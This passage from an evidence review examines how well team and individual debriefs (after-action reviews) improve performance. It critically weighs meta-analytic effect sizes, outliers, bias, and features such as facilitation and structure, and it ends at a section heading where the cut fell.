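Teammates can correct someone's mistaken account of an event or persuade them to abandon an accurate one. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973) in which high school students gave opinions on 30 issues, including whether to bus children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, the researchers formed groups of three students who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against the group's view. Most of the students who had favored busing came to oppose it.

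The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check the responses. On average, the students who had favored busing remembered having opposed it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their position. Students in a comparison group remembered their answers accurately.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about debriefs, because it concerned opinions about a public issue and the fourth student had come prepared to persuade. But some members of real teams have just as much influence. If the lead physician in the late-injection case had spoken first and said with complete conviction that he had told the nurse to enter the order, she might have come to remember it that way. The computer log would still have recorded when the order went in, but not what she had believed while she waited.

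Ellis and Davidi expect a debrief to check people's memories, because they have to consider a colleague's version before rejecting it. They add that people's willingness to accept another version depends on the expertise and authority of those in the room. A commander's mistaken account is therefore more likely to go uncorrected than a private's. This is also a drawback of having the commander admit an error early to encourage candor, because the others hear his version before giving their own.

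A team can keep the benefit by having everyone write a few lines about what they saw, believed and expected before anyone speaks. The commander can then speak first. If someone's account changes during the discussion, the group can check the notes and ask whether the person learned new facts or was only swayed by someone more senior. Separate accounts can still be wrong, since two people can make the same mistake independently, and the notes are much less useful if the team has already discussed the event on the way back.

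### Can a wrong explanation still help?

A team may perform better after a debrief even if it has misunderstood what happened. In *The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance*, Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues (2010) had 112 people do a simulated business task twice. Some reviewed their own performance, and others watched a film of someone else's review. Ellis and colleagues reported in a 2014 article that Ellis and Davidi's kind of review, in which people explain their own decisions, was no more effective than the film. Those who watched the film may have learned something true about the task, but nobody had explained their own decisions to them, so their improvement cannot have depended on an accurate account of those decisions.

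The same article reports that reviews work better when people attribute their results to specific things they did. Ellis and colleagues consider accuracy important but not the only thing that matters, because people who see themselves as the cause take more responsibility for what they do next. A soldier who blames the fog for missing a navigation point has nothing to practice. If he blames his preparation, he can study the next route for longer, and he may navigate better even if the fog was the real cause. But because he misjudged the cause, fog may mislead him again even when he has studied a route perfectly.

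Other benefits do not depend on the explanation. *How organizations learn*, a study by Ron, Lipshitz and Popper (2006) of post-flight reviews in an Israeli fighter squadron, found that the reviews also provided social comparison, social control and bonding. A pilot may prepare more carefully for a flight he expects his colleagues to review, whatever they conclude.

Better performance after a debrief therefore doesn't prove that the group found the true cause. Testing an explanation requires changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behavior changes. Nisbett and Wilson could tell that readers were wrong about the messy crib by comparing them with readers whose copy left it out. The hospital team can do the same kind of test in its timed simulation by keeping the old kind of request, which names nobody, in some runs.

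Finding out whether a true explanation is more useful than a false one takes another experiment. Suppose a facilitator leads some teams, chosen at random, to the real cause of the late injection and lets the others conclude that the drawer had jammed. The first teams start naming the person who will enter the order, and the others start keeping epinephrine in an unlocked box. If the researchers repeat the allergic emergency, both groups will probably give the drug sooner, so their times will not show who understood the problem. The researchers would need a different case, such as a patient who needs a blood transfusion that someone has to order. The unlocked box would not help there, so only the teams that had learned to name someone should be faster.

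## How much do debriefs improve performance?

People who hold debriefs usually perform better afterward than people who don't, by about half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. The evidence comes mainly from two meta-analyses, one of 31 studies and the other of 61. The first also reports the gain as 25 percent, a figure that trainers and researchers have repeated but that is easy to misread.

### The 2013 meta-analysis

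For *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli searched databases in psychology, medicine, education, business and military affairs for work that mentioned performance along with debriefs or after-action reviews. They found 1,561 references, read the abstracts, and chose 230 papers to examine. Of the studies they examined, 31 met their requirements.

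Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included a study only if it measured performance before and after the debrief, reported enough data to calculate an effect size, and used a debrief with all four defining elements. They excluded stress debriefing and samples with anyone under 16. They counted only effects on performance, which they defined broadly to include game scores, simulator reports, hospital records, and ratings by experts or by the participants.

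The 31 studies reported 111 effect sizes from 46 separate samples of participants. Because measurements of the same people are not independent, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted each sample only once in each average. The samples totaled 2,136 participants, with some teams counted as a single participant. On average, teams had about five members, debriefs lasted 18 minutes, and studies included about three debriefs. Most of the tasks were simulations.

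The average effect was 0.67. It was almost the same for teams as for individuals, and for medical samples as for others.

Three studies had effects of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71, far larger than the rest. On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 4.71 would raise the average to 107. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the methods or subject matter of these studies that could explain such large effects. Without the three studies, the average effect falls to 0.54, with an 80 percent credibility interval of 0.35 to 0.73.

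A credibility interval describes how much the true effect varies from one setting to another. Studies get different results partly because small samples vary by chance and partly because some debriefs work better than others. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimated that chance accounted for 79 percent of the variation among the remaining 43 samples. The rest had a standard deviation of 0.15. In a bell-shaped distribution, the middle 80 percent of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, so the 80 percent interval is 0.54 plus or minus 0.19.

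If these studies are typical, about eight debriefing programs in ten have a true effect between 0.35 and 0.73, with one in ten below that range and one in ten above it. The range describes how much effects vary among programs, whereas a confidence interval describes how precisely researchers know the average effect. The range also doesn't apply to individuals. Someone in a program with an effect of 0.54 may still get worse, because individual scores vary much more than program averages.

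The range is narrow only because it leaves out the three outliers. With all 46 samples, the standard deviation is 0.61, and the same calculation gives an interval from −0.11 to 1.45. All three outliers are high results, but the formula assumes an even spread on both sides, so they also extend the interval downward, below zero. The negative values are therefore not evidence that some debriefing programs do harm.

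### What a 25 percent improvement means

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe an effect of 0.67 as an improvement of about 25 percent over a control group. This percentage is not an increase in raw scores, so it doesn't mean that people who score 60 without a debrief would score 75 with one.

The paper's percentages match the area under a normal curve between the average and a point *d* standard deviations above it. This area is about 25 percent for an effect of 0.67, 10 percent for 0.25 and 38 percent for 1.20. Without a debrief, the average person scores higher than half of the group. Someone who scores 0.67 standard deviations above that average scores higher than about 75 percent of the group, so a debrief with this effect moves the average person up by about 25 percentile points.

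If people who have not held a debrief average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations would raise that average by 6.7 points.

| | Without a debrief | With a debrief |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 66.7 |
| Average person's rank among people without a debrief | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
| Share of people who score at least 70 | 16% | 37% |
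| Share of people who score at least 50 | 84% | 95% |

The average score rises by 11 percent. If the pass mark is 70, the number of people who pass more than doubles, but if it is 50, most people would have passed without a debrief. The same effect can sound large or small depending on how someone reports it. A randomly chosen person who held a debrief would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if debriefs had no effect. These conversions assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

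To convert an effect size into a percentage improvement, you need to know the average and the standard deviation. Suppose emergency teams take five minutes on average to give epinephrine. An effect size of 0.67 would save 40 seconds (13 percent) if the standard deviation is one minute, or 80 seconds (27 percent) if it is two minutes.

Researchers and trainers have repeated the percentage without this explanation. Muñoz (2022), for example, cites the meta-analysis for a "25% performance improvement". Afterburner, a corporate training firm, credits "rudimentary" debriefs with a gain of 23 percent, structured ones with 38 percent and an outside facilitator with an additional 27 percent. In the meta-analysis, however, the 23 percent is for debriefs without video or other media, the 38 percent is for team debriefs judged by the team's performance, and the 27 percent is for facilitated debriefs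 compared with no debrief.

An effect of 0.67 falls between medium and large by the usual benchmarks, proposed by the statistician Jacob Cohen, of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting*, a pilot study of a debriefing app for anesthesia teams, warns against applying these benchmarks rigidly, because an effect of 0.1 can mean a substantial reduction in suicides. A small improvement in how quickly a team treats an allergic reaction might matter more than a large improvement in a business game.

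### The 2021 meta-analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 107 effect sizes from 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. The average effect was 0.79 standard deviations, which would put the average participant in a review near the 79th percentile of people without one.

This is higher than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's figure, but it covers more than performance. QIC-WD lists the outcomes as attitudes (such as satisfaction and confidence), knowledge, processes (such as communication and leadership) and task performance. Someone can enjoy a review and leave it feeling more confident without doing the job any better. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) cites several studies in which trainees' opinions of a program had no relationship to how much they learned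 or how well they worked afterwards. Because the higher figure includes attitudes, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 figure is the better guide to performance.

The 2021 result does not independently confirm the earlier one either. Both meta-analyses drew on the same literature, so many of the 31 studies in the first are probably among the 61 in the second. A study that exaggerated the benefits of debriefing could therefore have raised both averages.

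In an evidence summary for teachers of health care students, the Australian Catholic University gives the 2013 meta-analysis a modest quality rating because the original studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. It rates the 2021 meta-analysis, by Keiser and Arthur, lower. Keiser and Arthur also included several kinds of study design, but according to the summary they did not analyze how much the results varied, and their checks for publication bias gave mixed results.

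*A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (Keiser and Arthur, 2022) examines when reviews work better or worse. Gonzalez (2023), in *Rapid Response After-Action Review*, reports its conclusion that reviews are more effective after complex tasks, such as resuscitating a patient. This could be because people have more to work out after a complicated event, whereas someone who has failed at a simple task may already know why.

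### Could the average be too high?

In 29 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, researchers compared people's performance after a debrief only with the same people's performance before it, so they could not separate the effect of the debrief from the effect of practice. In the pilot study of the debriefing app, anesthesia teams performed two difficult inductions of anesthesia with a debrief in between and did better the second time. They might have improved somewhat without the debrief, because they had just done a similar task.

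Researchers can deal with this problem by giving a second group the same practice without a debrief. *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* describes a trial in which 28 midwifery students worked through on-screen simulations of newborn resuscitation. The researchers randomly chose which students got a computer debrief after each scenario. In the first session, those students scored higher on nontechnical skills, which include decision making and teamwork.

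Studies without a comparison group did not show consistently larger effects than studies with one. They should have if practice accounted for much of the average gain. The average effect was 0.63 in the before-and-after samples and 0.72 in the 17 samples with a separate comparison group. Without the outliers, the averages were 0.56 and 0.52. In their meta-analysis of stress debriefing, by contrast, Stileman and Jones found such high effects in uncontrolled before-and-after studies that they removed those studies. They suspected that many of the participants had recovered with time.

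Tannenbaum and Cerasoli take the similar averages as evidence that debriefed teams would not have improved as much without debriefs. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two sets of studies involved different people and tasks. Many researchers also did not assign participants at random. If a hospital debriefs the teams that ask for it, those teams may be keener to improve, and comparing them with other teams would then exaggerate the debriefs' effect.

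Even a randomized trial may overstate the benefit specific to debriefing if the control group does nothing in its place. Debrief participants spend about 18 extra minutes thinking about the task, and another use of that time might help just as much, as filmed reviews did in the experiment by Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues.

Design thinking, a team approach to solving problems, may improve performance more than after-action reviews do. In *The Relative Effects of Design Thinking Versus After-Action Review on Team Performance*, Chen, Vashdi and colleagues (2025) compared the two at a manufacturing company and found that the teams using design thinking improved more over six months. They attribute part of the difference to changes in the teams' climate for learning and in their knowledge of who knew what. This result is consistent with the meta-analyses' finding that debriefs are better than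 nothing.

The average effect depended more on how researchers measured performance than on their choice of comparison. It was 1.07 with subjective ratings and 0.58 with objective measures. Instructors who know a team has debriefed may expect it to do better and score it more generously. Participants who rate themselves have another reason to see progress, since they have just spent time trying to improve. But bias may not explain the whole gap. An expert can judge whether a leader gave clear instructions, which a simulator's score may not capture, and a debrief may improve the instructions more than the score.

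The overall average of 0.67 is much closer to the objective figure than to the subjective one. This suggests that the studies with objective measures had more participants, because this kind of meta-analysis gives larger samples more weight. Excluding ratings entirely would lower the estimate only to 0.58.

Studies that found no benefit may also be missing, because researchers are less likely to write up a disappointing result and journals are less likely to accept it. Cradick (2014), in *Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, tried the method with college discussion groups, online and face to face, and found that overall it did not improve grades. This study was a master's thesis, so a search of journals alone would miss it.

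Only two of the 31 studies in the 2013 meta-analysis were unpublished. Their average effect was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.67 of the published ones, but two studies are too few to represent unpublished research in general. Studies with smaller samples tended to find larger effects, as would happen if small studies with poor results had gone unpublished, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and could easily be due to chance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also plotted effect size against sample size and saw no obvious gap where studies with poor results should have been.

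They also calculated a file-drawer count, the number of missing studies it would take to change their conclusion. If the missing studies averaged zero effect, 16 would bring the overall average below 0.5, and 108 would bring it down to about 0.2, since 46 samples averaging 0.67 and 108 averaging zero together average 0.2.

The calculation is less reassuring than it sounds. It shows how many missing studies would be needed to lower the average effect to a given level, but doesn't estimate how many exist. It also treats every study as equally large and assumes that the missing ones found no effect on average. If they had found slight harm, with an average of −0.2, 54 would be enough to bring the overall average down to 0.2. The count also starts from the average that includes the outliers. Without them, the average is 0.54 across 43 samples, and just four missing studies would bring it below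 0.5, though it would still take more than 70 to bring it below 0.2. Leaving out studies could easily have made a moderate effect look somewhat larger, but is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

An effect size of 0.5 to 0.6 is a safer estimate than either headline figure. The estimate is 0.54 without the outliers, 0.58 with only objective measures, and 0.52 with only samples that had a comparison group, again without the outliers. An effect in this range would put the average debriefed person at about the 69th to 73rd percentile of people who weren't debriefed. The true figure could be lower, because a study that avoids one of these weaknesses can still have the others.

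### Debriefs compared with training and feedback

Keiser and Arthur point out that their effect of 0.79 is larger than some of the largest effects that Arthur and other colleagues found for individual training methods in 2003. The 2003 paper combined 397 effect sizes from 162 sources of research on workplace training from 1960 to 2000. The average effect was 0.60 for trainees' reactions, 0.63 for what they learned, 0.62 for their behavior at work and 0.62 for results such as productivity.

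The two papers used different rules for which results to include, however. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies that followed a single group before and after training and dropped eight outliers. Under roughly the same rules, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's figure for debriefs is 0.52, based on the 15 samples that had a comparison group and were not outliers.

| What people received | Average effect (*d*) |
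|---|---|
| Reviews, several kinds of outcome (2021) | 0.79 |
| Debriefs, performance only (2013) | 0.67 |
| Debriefs, separate comparison group, no outliers (2013) | 0.52 |
| Workplace training, by kind of outcome (2003) | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Feedback (1996) | 0.41 |

On this comparison, debriefs are about as effective as training in general, or slightly less, but they may still be more worthwhile. In a trial like the one with midwifery students, both groups do the exercise, so the measured effect is only what the debrief adds to practice. A study of a training course may compare people who took the course with people who had no training. Debriefs are also short. Three 18-minute sessions take less than an hour, although somebody has to run the exercise first.

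Teamwork training is a closer comparison for teams. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) combined only controlled experiments, covering 72 programs and 8,439 participants. It found medium-sized effects both on how well people worked together and on what their teams achieved. A debrief is therefore one of several reasonable ways to improve a team.

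Feedback on its own seems to improve performance less than debriefs do. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effect sizes and found an average of 0.41. More than a third of the effects were negative, meaning performance was worse with feedback than without it. They argued that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention from the task to themselves. Debriefs include feedback, but they might avoid this problem because they focus on a specific event and rule out punishment.

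The difference between 0.41 and 0.52 only weakly supports that idea, because the two figures come from different people doing different tasks. A direct test would be to give every team the same facts about its performance but have only some teams discuss them.

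## Do teams gain more than individuals?

Teams and individuals gain about equally from debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an average effect of 0.66 standard deviations in 16 samples of team debriefs and 0.71 in 23 samples of individual debriefs. The other seven samples fall in neither group. The Army designed the method for teams, whose members can supply facts that one person lacks. But someone who debriefs individually has the facilitator's full attention and spends the whole discussion on their own decisions.

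Without the three outliers, the averages fall to 0.45 for teams and 0.57 for individuals. Chance could easily produce that gap, and the two groups of studies also involved different people and tasks. Team results were less consistent. Leaving out the outliers, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimated that eight in ten team programs have a true effect between 0.00 and 0.90. Among the individual programs, they found no more variation than chance would produce.

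### Three levels that can match or differ

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli suspected that the team average combined two situations. They distinguished who takes part in a debrief, whose improvement the participants discuss, and whose performance the researchers measure. Each can be the team or the individual, and a debrief is aligned when all three match.

After the late injection, the hospital could bring the lead physician, the resident and the nurse together, or a supervisor could talk with the nurse alone. Either conversation could cover how the three pass on orders or how the nurse does her own job. A researcher could then time the team's next injection or test each member separately.

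Tannenbaum and Cerasoli expected aligned debriefs to have larger effects, and the averages fit that prediction. One of their reasons was that a team that sets out to improve as a team is more likely to discuss how its members work together.

| Who took part | Whose improvement they discussed | Whose performance researchers measured | Samples | Average effect (*d*) | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
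| Team | Team | Team | 10 (176 teams) | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team | Team | Individual | 6 (370 people) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Individual | Individual | Individual | 19 (1,167 people) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Individual | Team | Individual | 2 (42 people) | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report no team debriefs aimed at improving individual members, and studies of individual debriefs rarely measure team performance. There is no information about whose improvement people discussed in two more samples of individual debriefs, which had an average effect of 0.94.

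### How two studies produced the largest effect

The effect of 1.20 is the most striking in the table, but it is also the least reliable. Its ten samples include two of the three outliers, which contributed only 32 of the 176 teams. Without those two, the average falls to 0.55. The third outlier, Qudrat-Ullah's (2007) study of people managing a simulated renewable resource, matters less because its 78 participants are a small part of a much larger group.

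Tannenbaum and Cerasoli kept the outliers in their main results and noted that the overall pattern was the same either way. Without the outliers, aligned debriefs still come first, but by much less, and the advantage of measuring teams over measuring individuals shrinks from 0.79 to 0.14.

The spread of results among the samples gives a rough estimate of how much that difference could vary by chance. Without the outliers, its standard error (the typical size of such chance variation) is about 0.25, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.14. With the outliers, the standard error is about 0.5, because two results far above the rest make the average less certain. The difference of 0.79 is then less than two standard errors, which is short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

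The CIPD (2023), the British professional body for human resources, reviewed research on effective teams and gave a range of 0.30 to 0.70 for the effect of debriefing and similar reflection on team performance. The trimmed figure of 0.55 is within that range, while 1.20 is far above it. The CIPD relied partly on Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, so its range does not independently confirm the trimmed figure.

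The larger of the two team outliers (an effect of 4.71) is a study by O'Donnell and colleagues (2010) that used simulation to teach an ergonomic way of moving patients. The other (3.81) is more informative about debriefing because it compared two ways of debriefing.

### Guided team self-correction in the US Navy

In *Guided team self-correction*, Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2008) worked with Navy command and control teams, 25 in a first study and 13 in a second. They built a model of how experts understand good teamwork and used it to organize the debrief. *Improving team coordination in primary-care settings via multifaceted team-based feedback*, which describes a version for clinics, explains that in this approach team members diagnose and solve their own problems, with guidance on which topics to cover and how to discuss them constructively.

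The Navy's training program for this kind of debrief divides teamwork into four skills: information exchange, communication delivery, supporting behavior, and initiative or leadership. *A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) adapts the program for Army squads and contrasts it with the Army's standard review, which follows the order of events and concentrates on tactics. According to the study, trainers often rush the standard review and pay little attention to what went well. If the emergency team used the Navy's approach, it might discuss good and bad examples of communication delivery from the whole event. One bad example would be the lead physician's request, which didn't name anyone.

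The comparison teams in the Navy studies also held debriefs, but theirs followed the order of events and involved members less in the discussion, as was usual for such teams. In the first study, teams that used guided self-correction developed more accurate mental models of teamwork. In the second, teams that used it worked together better and achieved better results.

Both groups held debriefs, so the difference between them should understate the benefit of guided self-correction over no debrief. That makes an effect of 3.81 even harder to accept at face value. Taken literally, it would put the average team using guided self-correction above more than 99.99 percent of comparison teams. McEwan and colleagues combined controlled studies of teamwork training and found only medium-sized effects on average.

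The small number of teams partly explains the size of the figure. If it comes from the 13 teams in the second study, the one that measured results, its standard error is roughly 0.9. The true effect could then be nearer 2, which is still very large, so chance alone doesn't adequately explain the figure.

The standard deviation used to calculate the effect size may matter more. Navy teams that do the same job after similar training may get very similar scores, and a small standard deviation turns a modest improvement into a huge effect. Suppose observers rate teams on a five-point scale and the standard deviation is 0.3. A gain of a little over one point, which would be welcome but would hardly transform a team, would then produce an effect size of 3.8.

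The measured outcomes were also close to what the teams had discussed. A team that discussed four teamwork skills in its debriefs has an advantage if observers then rate it on those skills, or if researchers compare its mental model with the one that organized its debriefs. The improvement can still be real, but it would probably be smaller on a measure less closely tied to the debriefs, such as how well the team handles an unfamiliar mission.

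Scott Tannenbaum, one of the study's four authors, later co-wrote the meta-analysis. The study is good evidence that debriefs organized around teamwork can be better than the usual kind, but it doesn't reliably show how much better. The teams that did better had an expert model, a discussion arranged by topic and a larger part in the conversation, so any of these could have helped.

Johnston and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tested the approach in the Army. Four infantry squads spent three and a half days on classes, simulations and live exercises, with debriefs that added teamwork, stress and medical care to the usual tactical discussion. Four other squads had one day of live exercises with standard reviews. The first group learned more and performed better, but it also had far more training, and the researchers could not assign squads at random. The debriefs may have contributed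 to the gains without being the main cause.

### A better debrief or a more sensitive measure?

The first two rows of the table differ only in the measure the researchers chose. In all 16 samples, a team took part and discussed how to improve as a team, so the same debrief could appear in either row. The rows therefore don't compare well-designed debriefs with badly designed ones.

Suppose the emergency team learns to name one person to enter each order, and its next patient gets epinephrine after one minute instead of seven. A researcher who times the injection will report a large improvement, but one who gives each member a written test on allergic emergencies may find none, because everyone already had that knowledge and the debrief was unlikely to change their scores.

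The way effect sizes are calculated can also make a team's gain look larger. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a debrief raises everyone's score by 4 points, the effect measured on individuals is 4/10, or 0.40. If each team of five is instead scored by the average of its members' scores, strong and weak members partly cancel out, so team scores vary less than individual scores. When teammates are no more alike than strangers, the standard deviation of the team averages is 10/√5, or about 4.5, and the same 4 points become an effect of 0.89.

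Teammates usually resemble one another to some extent, which makes the inflation smaller. If their scores have a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of team averages is about 7.2 and the effect size is 0.55. The difference between the team and individual effects is then almost exactly the gap between 0.41 and 0.55 in the trimmed results, though every person in the example improved by the same amount. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many team outcomes, such as the time to an injection, are not averages of individual scores. But because averaging can inflate team effects, equal effect sizes for teams and individuals need not represent equal improvement.

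The use of ratings could also have widened the gap. Across the meta-analysis, subjective ratings gave much larger effects than objective measures. If researchers used observers' ratings more often for teams than for individuals, some of the apparent benefit of alignment would come from the ratings instead. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli did not analyze alignment and type of measure together.

The last two rows are a better test of how to run a debrief because they hold the other two levels constant. In both, people debriefed individually and researchers measured individual performance, but some discussions focused on the person's own improvement and others on the team's. The aligned discussions, about the person's own improvement, had a larger effect, at 0.71 against 0.39, or 0.56 without the outlier. But the 0.39 comes from only 42 people in two samples, too few to establish that the choice of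 topic made the difference.

An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly assigning some teams to discuss their coordination and others to discuss each member's own skills, then measuring both team and individual performance in every team. If alignment improves the debrief, teams that discussed coordination should coordinate better than the others, while teams that discussed individual skills should have more skillful members. Comparing the two groups on the same measure would remove the problem of different scales.

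### Choosing whom to debrief

Team debriefs help teams, even if they don't help them more than individual debriefs help individuals. In *The comparative effectiveness of distributed and colocated team after-action reviews*, Jarrett, Glaze and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 492 people to 123 four-person teams. The teams that held reviews performed better than those that did not and had more confidence in their abilities as a team. The experiment had more than two-thirds as many teams as all ten samples behind the figure of 1.20 combined, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams with reviews were better to begin with. It did not compare teams with people who reviewed their work individually, so it cannot show which kind of debrief is more effective.

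There is still a good case for matching the debrief to whatever needs to improve, based more on how people come to understand a problem than on the size of the measured effects. A supervisor who debriefed only the nurse would learn why she had waited at the cabinet, but not why nobody had corrected her. The resident and the lead physician would not hear about the misunderstanding, so they would have no reason to act differently next time.

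Team discussion is a poor way to solve some problems. A resident who has trouble placing a breathing tube needs to practice with someone who can watch his hands, and his colleagues would gain little from an 18-minute discussion of his technique. He may also speak more freely about it without them. According to QIC-WD, Keiser and Arthur's results suggest that individuals do better when an expert leads the debrief, while teams do better leading their own.

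When either a team or an individual debrief would do, the team debrief saves the facilitator time. Debriefing five people together takes an average of 18 minutes, whereas five separate sessions of that length would take an hour and a half. A debrief is still worth holding when the match is imperfect, since the misaligned combinations had average effects of about 0.4. When one emergency exposes both a confused routine and a weak skill, the team can fix the routine together and the instructor can work on the skill with the resident afterwards.

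## Which features make a debrief more effective?

After deciding whom to debrief, an organization has to choose who leads the discussion, how closely to script it, whether to use a recording and how long to spend. There is much less evidence on these choices than there is that debriefs help, and the two meta-analyses seem to disagree about most of them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli looked at each feature separately. Keiser and Arthur had about twice as many studies and also looked at combinations, such as a team leading its own review with a video.

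| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli: average effect on performance (samples) | Without outliers | Keiser and Arthur: several kinds of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Facilitator 0.75 (34); no facilitator 0.25 (2) | 0.53; 0.25 | Self-led reviews work best for teams and with objective media; expert-led reviews work better for individuals |
| Structure | High 0.69 (13); moderate 0.54 (18); none 0.32 (1) | 0.56; 0.54; 0.32 | High structure helps in the military but makes little difference in health care |
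| Recordings and other media | With 0.66 (33); without 0.62 (6) | 0.53; 0.62 | Reviews with objective media are consistently more effective |
| Length | Correlation with effect size 0.08 (17) | Not reported | Reviews of more than 20 minutes do more for individuals than for teams |

"Objective media" are recordings, logs or scores that people consult in addition to their memories.

### Why these comparisons can mislead

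A moderator is a feature associated with larger or smaller effects. It doesn't necessarily cause the difference, because nobody randomly assigns studies to use video, for example. Researchers who use video may also have better simulators or spend longer training their facilitators.

A feature can appear to make debriefs more effective only because it was studied more often in places where debriefs work better. Suppose debriefs have an effect of 0.7 in simulation centers and 0.4 on hospital wards, with or without video. If eight of ten studies with video come from simulation centers, but only two of ten without video do, the average effects are 0.64 and 0.46, so video appears to add 0.18. The same problem can also hide a real benefit. If hospitals send their best facilitators to the teams in most trouble, and those teams improve slowly, good facilitation will look useless.

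Reviews seem to help more after complex tasks, as Gonzalez reports from Keiser and Arthur's 2022 meta-analysis. If facilitators mostly lead reviews of complex tasks, facilitated reviews may look more effective in a meta-analysis because of the task rather than the facilitator.

Comparing combinations of features leaves fewer studies in each group. Sorting 61 studies by who took part, who led the review and whether there was a recording produces eight groups with an average of fewer than eight studies each, so one or two unusual results can decide which combination looks best. An experiment that changes one feature and keeps the rest the same avoids these problems, but few researchers have run one.

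### Who should lead

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli expected a facilitator to help by asking the right questions, keeping the group away from irrelevant details, bringing in quiet members and making sure people set goals. Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the average effect of those without. But all three outliers had a facilitator, and without them the effect was only about twice as large.

The figure for debriefs without a facilitator is also very uncertain, because it comes from two samples with 53 participants or teams in total. If each study compared two equal groups, the standard error is about 0.27, so the true average could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.8. The average effect was 0.55 in ten other samples where Tannenbaum and Cerasoli could not tell whether there was a facilitator.

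Keiser and Arthur's result therefore doesn't contradict much. They found that the effect of who leads a review depends on its other features, and that self-led reviews did best when a team reviewed its performance as a team or when people had objective media. A self-led review can still be guided, since a team can work through a list of questions without an outsider in the room.

The late-injection case shows why teams might manage without a facilitator when individuals can't. With a video and the computer log, the emergency team could settle the facts without help, and each member could then say what they had believed. But the resident who has trouble placing a breathing tube can watch his failed attempts on video repeatedly without learning what his hands should have done. An expert who saw the attempt can tell him, which may be why, according to QIC-WD, objective records matter less when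 an expert reviews an individual's work.

*Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* tested a combination that Keiser and Arthur favor, in a trial of 40 operating room teams of three. Each team managed a simulated crisis. Researchers then randomly assigned teams to review the video of the crisis by themselves or with a trained instructor, and every team went on to manage a different crisis. Both groups improved significantly on a standard rating of teamwork in emergencies, and their gains did not differ significantly.

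The trial is weaker support for self-led debriefs than it may seem, because with about 20 teams in each group it could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation in either direction. Every team had a debrief, so practice may also explain part of the improvement. But for a hospital with few instructors, self-led debriefs only need to be nearly as good as instructor-led ones, because the hospital can hold many more of them.

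### How much structure to provide

A debrief's structure can be a sequence of topics or an exact script. *More Than 1 Way 2 Debrief* (2018), a critical review of methods in health care simulation, describes several formats that divide the conversation into three or more phases. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli rated structure as high if the protocol gave exact questions and procedures, and as moderate if it set specific goals but let the leader choose how to reach them. They expected structure to help because people who don't have to manage the discussion can concentrate on what happened.

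The averages fall in the predicted order, from 0.69 for high structure to 0.54 for moderate and 0.32 for low. But the highest figure includes both team outliers, and without them the gap between high and moderate structure is only 0.02. The lowest figure comes from one study, which counts as a single data point in the analysis. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no debriefs with low structure. Their results suggest that an exact script is no better than a looser plan, but they can't show whether having a plan is better than having none.

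Keiser and Arthur compared more structured reviews with less structured ones and found that structure mattered in the military studies but not in the health care ones. QIC-WD tells child welfare agencies that structure is unimportant, which fits only the health care studies. Rank may not explain the difference. A fixed order of questions gives a private a turn to speak, but surgical teams have a steep hierarchy too. "Less structured" may also mean different things in the two fields. An instructor at a simulation center who has learned to lead a discussion in phases may follow them without a written protocol.

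In *Helping Teams to Help Themselves*, Eddy and colleagues (2013) compared structured and unstructured debriefs. They followed 174 business students in 35 teams through four business cases over ten weeks. All the teams led their own debriefs, some without guidance and others with a guide that incorporated lessons from earlier debriefs. The guided teams worked together better, and teams that worked together better also performed better and were more enthusiastic about future teamwork.

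Eddy and colleagues randomly assigned whole class sections, and only nine of them, so one unusually good instructor could have affected the comparison. The link between teamwork and performance is also a correlation. Teams with able members may work together smoothly and get better results whatever kind of debrief they hold. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a guide improves teamwork than that it improves performance.

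More detailed guidance can also direct attention to the wrong subject. In *After Action Reviews in Teams*, Mete (2020) had 56 three-person teams do a problem-solving task that required creativity, hold a review and try again. The reviews focused on teamwork, the task or both, or were generic, with no set focus. Teams that discussed only their teamwork improved less than teams that covered both subjects. They also improved less than teams with the generic review, which Mete had not expected. The generic review led to more information sharing and mutual help than the review that covered both.

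This seems to conflict with the Navy studies, in which teams did better after debriefs that covered four teamwork skills. The Navy teams already had procedures and assigned roles, so they may have most needed to improve their coordination. A new team with an unfamiliar puzzle may need to talk about the puzzle. Mete had only about 14 teams for each kind of review, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to give every team the same list of topics.

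### Whether to use recordings

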